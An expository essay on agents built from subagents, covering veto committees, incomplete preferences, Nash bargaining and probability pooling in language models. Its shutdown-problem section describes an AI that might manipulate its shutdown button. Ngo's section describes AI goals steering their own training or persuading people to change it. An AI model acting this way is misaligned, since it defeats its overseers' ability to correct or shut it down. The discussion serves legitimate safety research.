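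A drive can also forecast badly and still be right about what matters. Suppose the damage drive puts the risk of an accident at 10 percent per step, while the explore drive correctly puts it at 1 percent. After 100 steps without an accident, the damage drive's weight has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.00003. An accident on the next step would multiply its relative weight by ten, but the drive would still have almost no influence, even though damage is as bad for the robot as before.

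Critch acknowledges that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way is often considered an error. He suggests that if a person were a mixture of such outlooks, a shift of weight might feel to that person like finding the answer to a moral question. For a robot with a single set of sensors, it seems better to use the drives' track records to improve a shared forecast without changing their weights. This gives up the gains from betting, which were worth 7 points each to Alice and Bob, but drives that share a forecast have nothing left to bet on.

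## Committees in which every subagent has a veto

When drives share decisions in proportion, each still loses some, and a single loss may be enough to break a robot. A stricter rule gives every drive a veto, so the agent changes its situation only if no drive objects. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, described such agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He wanted to know what an agent must be like if nobody can exploit it, not to find a fair rule.

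### Preferences with gaps

The usual view is that a rational agent must maximise a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The main argument for this is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge this person a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

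Wentworth pointed out that an agent can be safe from such a trader without having a utility function. His example is an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered a mushroom one, and vice versa. It behaves like a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, neither cares about the other's topping, and either can block a swap. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings.

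This agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains how to tell such a gap from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make them choose it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

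Wentworth shows that if there are finitely many options and an agent's preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes has exactly those preferences. Each member scores every option, and the committee prefers Y to X when every member scores Y at least as high as X and at least one scores it higher. The committee needs only one member to represent a complete ranking, but two to represent the pizza preferences.

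Such an agent's choices depend on what it already has, and therefore on its history. Economists had noticed that people tend to keep what they have, and often explained this by assuming that preferences change with possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, offers an explanation in which preferences stay the same but are incomplete.

### Three drives that cannot leave Halt

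In the three-drive example, suppose the robot has halted. Switching to fast work would lower the score of the drive to avoid damage from 9 to 0, so that drive would veto it. Switching to careful work would lower that drive's score from 9 to 8 and the score of the drive to save effort from 8 to 5, so both would veto it. The robot therefore stays halted, even though the drive to finish the task scores 0.

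The committee also can't move if it starts at Careful or Fast. From Careful, the damage drive blocks Fast and the drive to finish the task blocks Halt. From Fast, the drives to finish the task and to save effort block both alternatives. The damage drive then stays at 0, where its veto is useless because no change could make it worse off.

A veto gives a drive the strongest possible protection against loss, even if the drive has a weight of 0.01 or the others outnumber it a hundred to one. It also avoids the scale problem, because the rule depends only on whether a change would make a drive worse off. But a veto favors the starting state, so it can't help a drive that starts from a bad position.

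The rule also needs a definition of "no change", which is hard to give when the world changes on its own. If a robot is already rolling towards a staircase and the default is to keep rolling, any one subagent can veto braking.

Adding members makes deadlock more likely. If each member independently objects to 1 percent of proposals, a committee of three blocks about 3 percent of them, a committee of 100 blocks 63 percent, and a committee of 500 blocks more than 99 percent.

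### Why the members would trade their vetoes

Wentworth's 2019 argument left out uncertainty, but he conjectured that an agent nobody could exploit would still look like a committee once uncertainty was added. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would do better to merge.

The weakness of the veto rule is that it can keep the agent from reaching an outcome that is better for one member and no worse for the other. Suppose a third pizza, with extra mushrooms, is available. The mushroom member scores it 2, an ordinary mushroom pizza 1 and pepperoni 0. The pepperoni member scores pepperoni 1 and the others 0. The agent has an ordinary mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni, then swap the pepperoni for extra mushrooms. The mushroom member vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps the ordinary mushroom pizza, although extra mushrooms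 would have raised that member's score from 1 to 2 and left the other's at 0.

The same loss can occur without a sequence of swaps. Suppose the agent has a two-thirds chance of holding a mushroom pizza and being offered pepperoni, and a one-third chance of holding pepperoni and being offered extra mushrooms. The table shows what the members expect from different agreements before they know which will happen.

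| Agreement | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always take extra mushrooms, take pepperoni half the time | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Always take extra mushrooms, take pepperoni three times in four | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Take both whenever offered | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every agreement to trade is at least as good for both members as using their vetoes, and the one in the third row is better for both. The members don't need a common unit, because each compares only its own scores. Under each of these agreements, the agent acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores, which is 1 for mushroom, 1 for pepperoni and 2 for extra mushrooms, so its preferences no longer have a gap. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if the members make every deal of this kind, the committee turns into an agent with a single utility function.

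The argument requires members that can estimate how often each offer will come, judge gambles by their expected score, and commit to giving up a veto. The commitment is needed because the mushroom member will want to block the trade when the agent is holding a mushroom pizza and is offered pepperoni. Hunger and fatigue can't make such a commitment, although evolution or training might produce an animal that behaves as if they had.

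When subagents merge, a member that trades away its veto does better on average but can lose any particular decision. A drive that guards against an unrecoverable loss should therefore trade its veto only for a large gain. In the three-drive example, when the robot is halted, the damage drive already has its favourite option, so every lottery that includes another option is worse for it. For it to give up its veto, the other drives would have to offer it something in a different decision.

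### Planning ahead without merging

Sami Petersen rejects the conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), arguing that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still never follow a plan that is worse than another available plan. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell get their result by assuming an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest.

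In the sequence of two swaps, this agent discards the plan of keeping the ordinary mushroom pizza because it can get extra mushrooms instead. It may then stop at pepperoni or swap again for extra mushrooms. Petersen proves that such agents avoid plans that are worse by their own standards, even under uncertainty. But his rule doesn't protect each member as a veto would. If the agent stops at pepperoni, the mushroom member goes from 1 to 0.

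Thornley defends incomplete preferences with a simpler policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that gave up extra mushrooms for pepperoni would refuse to swap the pepperoni for ordinary mushrooms. Gustafsson objected that an option that is no longer available gives the agent no reason to refuse anything now. Thornley replied that he was predicting what advanced artificial agents might do, and that they might follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it.

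Wentworth had a different objection to Petersen's proposal. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences seem to close at the start. Petersen's article had already discussed a similar worry, using the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water and walks towards one of them at random. If it heads for the hay, an observer can soon predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. Petersen is right about what the mule prefers, but Wentworth's concern seems more important for a minority drive, because a drive gains little from plans that the agent could have chosen but didn't.

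### Two vetoes and a shutdown button

This dispute matters for AI safety, where designers want an AI that turns itself off when someone presses a button, and that neither prevents the press nor causes it. An agent with no preference about whether the button gets pressed seems promising, but in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth explains how trades like those between the pizza members could lead it to manipulate the button. The agent might press the button itself when its work was going badly and block it when its work was going well, keeping the overall chance of a press the same. He remained unsure whether Petersen's proposal solved the problem.

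Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) describes an AI with two subagents, one with the goal of doing the AI's normal work and the other with the goal of shutting down properly. The AI acts, then someone does or doesn't press a shutdown button, and then the AI acts again. Both subagents must agree to an action, or the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing. The working subagent plans as if the button is certain to stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent as if it is certain to be pressed. Each treats the button's state as something nothing in the world can influence, so neither has a reason to tamper with it.

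The table gives invented scores for some first actions, each judged on the subagent's own assumption about the button.

| First action | Working subagent | Shutdown subagent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | Default |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10 | 0 | Vetoed |
| Switch off for good | 0 | 10 | Vetoed |
| Build an obedient successor, equipped mainly for work | 9 | 3 | Allowed |
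| Build an obedient successor, equipped mainly for shutdown | 4 | 8 | Allowed |

The shutdown subagent's veto stops the AI from creating machines that could never be turned off, and the working subagent's veto stops the AI from giving up its work before anyone has pressed the button. Neither veto protects the button. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the shutdown subagent would not object to someone removing the button, since this subagent assumes the button will be pressed anyway.

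For the second action, the subagents make a bet like the one between Alice and Bob over the colour of the cake. Each gives up all control in the case it treats as impossible, so whichever is right about the button decides what the AI does next.

Both subagents prefer either obedient successor to the default, so their vetoes don't determine which one the AI builds. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the working subagent. A commenter replied that this may be impossible, because the shutdown subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got an equal share. Another rule, such as a formula from bargaining theory, must divide the gains.

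The default action raises the same difficulty as Halt does for the robot. If the shutdown subagent can do no better than the default, it will veto everything else and the AI will never do any work. Another commenter worried about actions that lose 1 point now but gain 10 at every later step, because a subagent certain of an imminent shutdown would see only the loss. Wentworth replied that the two subagents have different goals, so an action that loses one a point may not lose the other any.

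Because of the false assumptions about the button, the AI would also bet that a press is unrelated to whether a person wants to press it, and anyone who knew better could win money from it. If the subagents merged as *Why Not Subagents?* describes, Wentworth expects the combined agent to act on a probability of a press that mostly reflected the subagents' bargaining power rather than the evidence.

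Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, an approach that doesn't involve a committee. He proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent ignore how likely it is to be shut down at any particular time.

### Whether there is really a committee

Wentworth's result shows that a committee can describe an agent's preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has inner parts. The unanimity rule provides all the protection for minority drives, and a single agent that keeps what it has unless it finds something clearly better would behave the same way. For example, a person might keep their current pension because comparing it with the alternatives is too much work, even if no part of them is attached to it. Petersen makes a similar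 distinction between building a group out of subagents and building one agent with incomplete preferences.

Behaviour doesn't reveal the members' preferences, either. The pepperoni member could prefer extra mushrooms to ordinary mushrooms, rather than scoring both at 0, and the pizza agent would make exactly the same swaps under the veto rule. One argument that subagents are real is that evolution can rearrange a system made of them without producing wasteful cycles, whereas small changes to most other designs would produce some. This is a conjecture, and Wentworth himself thought the real test would be to look for subagents inside bacteria, brains or trained neural networks.

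The fixed committee also fits people poorly because the strength of human drives changes with context. The smell of a bakery, for example, can make someone hungry. Wentworth's method can handle this by including the person's inner state in each option, so that "at home, hungry" and "at home, full" count as different options. He treats a traveller's preferences the same way. If someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia, then New York counts as two options, one for each starting city.

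Adding hidden states makes the description more accurate but harder to test, because an observer can explain almost any reversal by adding another one. The description also leaves out how strong each drive is. A very hungry person who is slightly tired will normally get up and eat, but under a veto rule, slight tiredness could stop them as firmly as a broken leg.

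## Nash bargaining inside one agent

A veto ignores how strong a drive is, and a weighted sum needs a common unit that the drives don't have. In 1950 John Nash published a rule that avoids both problems, which he designed for two people dividing the gains from a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied it to moral theories, and it works for any drives that score their options.

### The product of gains

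Kibris (2008) describes a bargaining problem as the set of payoffs that the players could agree on, together with the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks the agreement with the highest product of gains over that point. When the players have unequal weights, as drives usually do, it maximises

(u_1 − d_1)^(w_1) × … × (u_n − d_n)^(w_n).

Here u_i is drive i's score for the option, d_i is its score at the disagreement point, and w_i is its weight. An option is eligible only if u_i ≥ d_i for every drive.

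If the disagreement point in the three-drive example is zero for every drive, Careful has a Nash product of 7^0.5 × 5^0.3 × 8^0.2, or about 6.5. Fast and Halt each give one drive a score of zero, so their products are zero however much the other drives gain. The robot therefore works carefully, although Fast had the highest weighted sum with the same weights. An option that left a drive with no gain would have a product of zero even if that drive's weight were only 0.01.

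Multiplying the damage scores by ten multiplies every option's product by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant can change the ranking. If every damage score rises by 6 and the disagreement point stays at zero, Fast wins by 8.7 to 7.3. The choice stays the same only if the disagreement point also rises by 6.

The protection is also weaker than the two zeros suggest. If the drive to avoid damage scored Fast at 1.4 instead of 0, Fast would win. Nash also allowed the players to agree on a lottery. Under the best lottery for the robot, it works fast 44 percent of the time and carefully the rest, with a product of 6.9. That is a poor choice if working fast once can break the robot. To rule out such a lottery, the drive to avoid damage would have to score Fast below about −10.

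### Where the product comes from

Nash proved that only the product meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the agreement is Pareto optimal.
- **Symmetry:** players in identical positions gain equally. The weighted version drops this condition.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling or shifting a player's scores, including the score at the disagreement point, changes nothing.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the players would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.

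The last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the two differ. Arrow's applies when preferences change and the options stay the same, while Nash's applies when some options are removed and preferences stay the same. Luce and Raiffa objected to Nash's condition in 1957 because what a player is entitled to may depend on the best score it could get. If Fast is removed, for example, the best score available to the drive to finish the task falls from 10 to 7.

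*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) applies the independence condition only when every player's highest attainable score stays the same. The resulting rules still multiply the players' scores, each divided by that player's maximum, but the weights can change with bargaining power. Inside one agent, a drive's influence could then depend on which options are on the list, as it does under the Borda count.

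Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, reaches the product differently in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022). The essay is the first in a series on "geometric rationality", named that because the weighted product is a geometric mean. He starts from two rival rules, the weighted sum and the lowest-score rule, which both have the scale problem.

Garrabrant shows that there is a scale on which the two rules agree, and that the option they agree on is Nash's. To find this scale for the robot, divide each drive's scores by what it expects from the best lottery:

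| Option | Finish the task | Save effort | Avoid damage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Halt | 0 | 1.18 | 2.01 | 0.76 |
| 44% Fast, 56% Careful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fast, Careful and any mixture of them all have the same sum. The lowest-score rule picks the lottery in the last row, because every other choice leaves some drive below 1. The argument doesn't supply the weights or the zero points, which Garrabrant says have to come from somewhere else.

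### Saving the world or playing video games

Later in the series, Garrabrant imagines a person with two conflicting goals. Two thirds of the person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The person might live in any of five equally likely worlds, and an hour of effort does five times as much good in world 5 as in world 1. The simplest compromise is to spend two thirds of the time on saving the world, whichever world it turns out to be. If full effort does 1 unit of good in world 1 and 5 units in world 5, this compromise yields 10 units of good and 1.67 worlds' worth of play in total across the five worlds.

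The two parts can do better by agreeing on a plan for all five worlds in advance. With these weights, maximising the product is the same as maximising the amount of play times the square of the good done.

| Worlds given to effort | Good done | Worlds left for play | Good² × play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
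| All five | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan puts all effort into the three worlds where it does the most good and leaves the other two for play. Both parts get more than they would from splitting the time in every world.

With the same units, a weighted sum leaves no time for play, because even in world 1 an hour of effort adds 2/3 to the sum and an hour of play adds only 1/3. The sum reproduces the bargain only if a unit of good counts for between a sixth and a quarter as much as a world's worth of play, and the example doesn't include an exchange rate between the two.

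Garrabrant then criticises his own model. The person may care equally about saving the world in all five worlds, but probably cares about playing games only in the actual one. In world 5, they get no play, and play in another possible world doesn't make up for that. Garrabrant therefore splits the wish to play into five wishes, one per world, each with a weight of 1/15. The person now spends none of their time on effort in world 1, half in world 2, two thirds in world 3, three quarters in world 4 and four fifths in world 5. The good done falls from 12 to 10, but the person gets some play in every world.

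Splitting the drive changed the result only because the parts have different goals. Splitting it into identical copies would have changed nothing, because the copies' exponents add up to the original weight. A designer can therefore protect a minority drive by choosing to count it as several drives, and the rule does not specify when that is legitimate.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group with reasonable preferences must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof for readers without much mathematics. The proof assumes that each member and the group as a whole obey the four axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness rules out gaps in preferences, and transitivity rules out cycles. The other two axioms concern gambles. Independence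 means that if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of C is mixed into both. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem also assumes that the group respects unanimity. If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of those members also finds it better, the group does too.

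The main step of the proof uses a fair coin. Suppose hunger wants a meal and fatigue wants a nap. In the first gamble, heads brings both and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the meal and tails only the nap. Each drive has an even chance of getting what it wants in either gamble, so both drives are indifferent, and so is the agent. By expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. If getting neither is worth 0 to the agent, the meal and the nap together are worth as much as the meal alone plus the nap alone. A similar step shows that the meal alone is worth hunger's score for it times a fixed weight.

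Nash's rule also ranks the two gambles equally, but unlike Harsanyi's, it doesn't value a gamble at the average of its outcomes' values. Suppose the disagreement point is getting neither the meal nor the nap. The meal alone has a product of zero because fatigue gains nothing, and the nap alone has a product of zero because hunger gains nothing. A coin toss between them gives both drives an expected gain, so its product is positive. The agent therefore prefers the toss to either outcome, which violates the independence axiom.

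### A couple who keep a bargain

Garrabrant accepts this consequence and rejects the axiom. His example treats a married couple as a single agent. Alice would rather move to Atlanta, and Bob would rather move to Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. The scores below are invented and assume equal weights and a disagreement point of zero.

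| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

If Boston and Atlanta were the only options, the couple would pick Boston. Once California is also possible, they plan on Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does well in most cases. Mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses their preference.

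Garrabrant's couple are safe from a money pump as long as they honour what they agreed, or would have agreed, before they knew how things would turn out. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and a trader offers to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they compared the two cities afresh, they would pay. They refuse because Atlanta was Alice's share of a plan that favoured Bob.

One objection is that Alice and Bob could have reached the same plan by maximising a weighted sum of their scores. If Alice's scores had between three and nine times the weight of Bob's, they would choose California when it is available and Atlanta otherwise. They could bargain once over the weights and obey the independence axiom from then on. *Total utilitarianism is fine* shows more generally that when the frontier of possible agreements curves outwards, every Pareto optimal agreement maximises some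 weighted sum.

The method works poorly when the frontier is straight. Suppose two drives share ten hours and value every hour equally. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all ten hours to the drive with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every division gives the same sum. Maximizing the product gives each drive five hours. Fixed weights can also stop matching the bargain when the agent learns something new. Suppose the person with the video games adopts an exchange rate of one fifth, which reproduces the original bargain, and then learns that effort does as much good in every world as it does in world 5. The weighted sum now leaves no time for play, while a new bargain would leave a third of the time.

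*Total utilitarianism is fine* answers that a drive which valued every hour equally would be just as happy with a coin toss for all ten hours as with five for certain. If it prefers the even split, its scores don't reflect what it values. On this view, the product adds a dislike of risk that none of the drives has. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the related point that maximising the product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Dulberg and colleagues' simulated animal supports using the sum. Its rewards shrink as each need approaches its target, and a plain sum was enough to keep four needs in balance.

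The sum gives a good answer when the drives' scores are right and share a unit. Otherwise, a mistake about scale can make the sum override a drive completely, but it doesn't change which option has the highest product.

Critics also deny that the product expresses a preference, because Harsanyi's theorem allows only the sum to do so. They regard the product as a rule for governing a group, like a constitution or a voting system, and see no reason for it to obey axioms about rational preference. Garrabrant asks in response why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. This question is harder to dismiss for a person made of competing drives than for a married couple.

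Another proposal keeps the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. It treats "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, which the couple may value differently. Wentworth used the same method to fit a traveller's preferences, and in both cases the drawback is that it can explain away almost any reversal.

### What scale invariance throws away

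Ignoring scale protects a drive from a badly chosen unit, but it also discards real differences in scale. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers tokens that Bob can exchange for far more money than Alice can. In the version discussed in its comments, there are 100 tokens, each worth 10 million dollars to Bob and one cent to Alice. Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice out of the proceeds, but the rule can select that deal only if payments are among the options.

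Drives have no money to exchange, so the essay suggests that they trade weights instead, as the principals do in Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning. Fatigue could then give up some influence tomorrow in return for sleep tonight. The trade would reveal how much the sleep mattered to it, at least compared with tomorrow's decisions.

### The disagreement point

Two people who can't agree on a deal can walk away, but drives that share a body have nowhere to go. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point, and in the three-drive example the choice between such candidates decides almost everything:

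| If the drives fail to agree | Disagreement scores | Best single option | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drive gets zero | 0, 0, 0 | Careful | 44% Fast, 56% Careful |
| Every drive gets its lowest score | 0, 5, 0 | All tie at zero | 67% Fast, 30% Careful, 3% Halt |
| The robot halts | 0, 8, 9 | Halt | Halt |
| A random drive decides | 8, 8.8, 1.8 | None is eligible | 80% Fast, 20% Halt |

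The scores are in the order finish, effort, damage. In the third row, the robot is stuck for the same reason as the committee with vetoes. In the fourth row, no agreement is better for every drive than the random choice.

Even an option nobody wants can move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, a grantmaker who splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

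| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal and the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score. With the first three applications, that point is 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the rat experiments lowers the point to −50 and 0, and cash transfers then win, with gains of 60 and 10 against 65 and 9 for disease eradication. The humans-only theory gets its favourite because someone submitted a proposal that neither theory supports. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt solve this by taking the lowest scores only from Pareto optimal options, which excludes the rat experiments.

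A player who can choose what happens if there is no agreement has a reason to make that outcome worse for the others. Suppose two drives with equal weights are dividing ten free hours, and both get nothing if they disagree. Each gets five. Now suppose the first can respond to disagreement with a disruption as bad as losing one hour for itself and four for the second. The Nash rule then gives the first drive 6.5 hours and the second 3.5, although the disruption never happens. A craving that would spoil an evening's work unless satisfied would have this kind of power. Unlike hunger, a learned subagent that can predict the bargain might plan such threats.

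Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, removes the need to choose an arbitrary disagreement point in advance. For two players, his rule chooses the agreement and the reference point together to maximize the product of their gains. However, a player that can make terrible outcomes possible can still move the reference point.

Threats also depend on commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how credible commitments make new forms of cooperation possible but also let several parties lock in incompatible demands. The agenda concerns separate, powerful AIs, but the same problem could arise between subagents. If two drives each commit to disrupting the day unless they get seven of the ten hours, both will carry out the threat.

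### Goals that bargain over their own future

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo has the drives bargain over what the agent will come to want, rather than over what it does. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and act to protect themselves. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals simpler and more systematic, and its values change as that goal bargains with the others. Outside incentives affect the goals' bargaining positions but don't determine the result.

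Ngo offers this as an alternative to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI will simplify its values until only one remains. In a coalition, an old and unsophisticated goal can keep its influence because it already had a share before the newer goals became sophisticated. He compares this to the way his childhood goals still affect his behaviour.

An agent can't always keep its old goals unchanged when its beliefs change. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. He could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. To keep the original goal, he would have to act on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals about a world in which God existed. Guaranteeing a drive a share of influence therefore does little to protect it unless someone can say what the drive would want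 under the agent's new beliefs.

The bargain matters in a trained AI only if the goals can affect training. Ngo writes that the AI might select its own training data, explore or think in ways that steer its updates, or persuade people to change the training. He also suggests that a goal aligned with human interests could gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. In Nash's terms, the possibility of a warning makes disagreement worse for the other goals.

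Ngo calls these ideas "speculative and vague". One critic objected that chess engines are useful agents with a single goal and no internal coalition. The critic also argued that selection tends to turn subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose, as in the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that behaves like a single jellyfish. Another objection is that a coalition might dissolve itself by picking a leader at random. Ngo replied that the members could make a much better deal than picking a random leader, and compared the danger to countries sometimes falling into dictatorship.

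### What makes an inner bargain binding

Every agreement in this approach works only if it is kept later. Alice relies on Bob to accept Atlanta after the California job has fallen through, and an old goal keeps its share only if the later agent respects the agreement. Ngo regards the problem of ensuring compliance as unsolved. A later agent may face enormous pressure to break a costly promise, especially if an earlier version made it by mistake. The earlier version was also usually too unsophisticated to predict whether its successor would comply.

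Ngo suggests, by symmetry, that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ainslie's drinker reasons in much the same way, so good excuses for breaking a commitment are a danger here too. Ngo adds that an agent that has become richer and more capable often gives up little by keeping old promises, which protects small shares better than large ones.

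In 2025 Ngo shifted the emphasis from promises to procedures that each subagent does best by following. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, and neither has to reveal how much they like cake. Ngo proposed markets for combining subagents' predictions, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values. Critics replied that such procedures can leave every subagent worse off than a fully merged agent would. He accepted some inefficiency in exchange for not having to trust whoever ends up in control.

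People can also use an outside enforcer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1978 that a person's present and future selves play a non-cooperative game, in which no authority makes the players keep their agreements. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, Schrage (2026) revives this idea for people who delegate decisions to AI agents, and describes the selves as sharing "a body but not their preferences". An AI assistant told in the morning to refuse a 3 p.m. order for drinks could enforce the morning's plan. Unless both selves had some say in the instructions, it would also give the morning self a power over the afternoon self that no bargain had granted.

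## A language model as a pool of subagents

Nash's rule multiplies the drives' gains, and neural networks do something similar with probabilities in their last step. Lee, Kondor and Ngo built a theory of subagents on this fact in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat any such probability distribution as an agent that favours the outcomes it considers likely. They take this idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and then acts to bring them about. A hungry agent, for example, would give a high probability to finding food.

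Subagent i is then a distribution P_i, and it scores an outcome o at ln P_i(o). If the whole agent draws its outcomes from a distribution P, the subagent's welfare is its average score,

P(o₁) ln P_i(o₁) + P(o₂) ln P_i(o₂) + …,

which is never above zero. The logarithm comes from the way developers train language models, which is to make the log-probability of the training text as high as possible.

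### Two ways to pool

Let the members of a pool have weights β that add up to 1. Linear pooling averages their probabilities:

P(o) = β₁ P₁(o) + … + βₙ Pₙ(o).

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, with the weights as exponents:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the total of these products over all outcomes.

Linear pooling amounts to random dictatorship, in which one member is drawn with probability equal to its weight and acts alone. Under logarithmic pooling, an outcome needs some support from every member. Suppose there are two outcomes, and one member gives the second a probability of one in a million while another gives it 50 percent. With equal weights, the linear pool gives this outcome 25 percent and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.1 percent. A member that gave it exactly zero would veto it outright under logarithmic pooling. But softmax, the function that produces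 a language model's probabilities, never gives exactly zero, and a low weight greatly weakens a near-veto. If the objecting member had a weight of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the logarithmic pool would give the outcome 20 percent.

A language model's last layer gives each token a number called a logit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If one part of the network adds 2 to a token's logit and another part adds 1, the result before dividing is e^(2+1) = e² × e¹, so adding logits multiplies probabilities. If the logits are the weighted sum β₁ ln P₁ + … + βₙ ln Pₙ, softmax produces the logarithmic pool. Any network that adds up contributions before a softmax therefore pools them logarithmically, even if its designers didn't think of the contributions as subagents.

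In the three-drive example, one can treat each drive's scores as logits and pool the drives with their original weights:

| Pool | Fast | Careful | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 73.4% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
| Linear | 69.3% | 8.1% | 22.6% |

The logarithmic pool makes the compromise option three times as likely as the linear pool does. Halt is ten times as likely under the linear pool, because there the drive to avoid damage sometimes determines the action alone.

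The scale problem affects the two pools differently. Multiplying the damage scores by ten makes the damage drive put almost all its probability on Halt. With the logarithmic pool, the agent then works carefully 65 percent of the time and almost never works fast. With the linear pool, it still works fast 69 percent of the time, because a member with a weight of 0.2 determines only a fifth of the pooled probability.

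### When every member gains

Suppose an assistant can answer a request, ask a question about it, or refuse. Its two members have equal weights and both usually prefer to answer, but they disagree about whether asking or refusing is the better alternative. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two members' probabilities for each action and takes the square root, which gives 0.90 for answering and 0.03 for each of the other two. Dividing these by their total of 0.96 gives the probabilities in the table.

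| Who acts | Answer | Ask | Refuse | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 | −0.533 |
| B alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.533 | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 | −0.445 |

Each member does better in the logarithmic pool than alone, and worse in the linear pool. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that a member's gain from joining a pool is

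H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool departs from the member and is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the pool is less spread out than the member. In the example, entropy falls from 0.358 to 0.277, and subtracting the divergence of 0.041 from that drop leaves a gain of 0.040.

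The formula explains why linear pooling can never benefit every member. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than the members are on average, so at least one member must lose.

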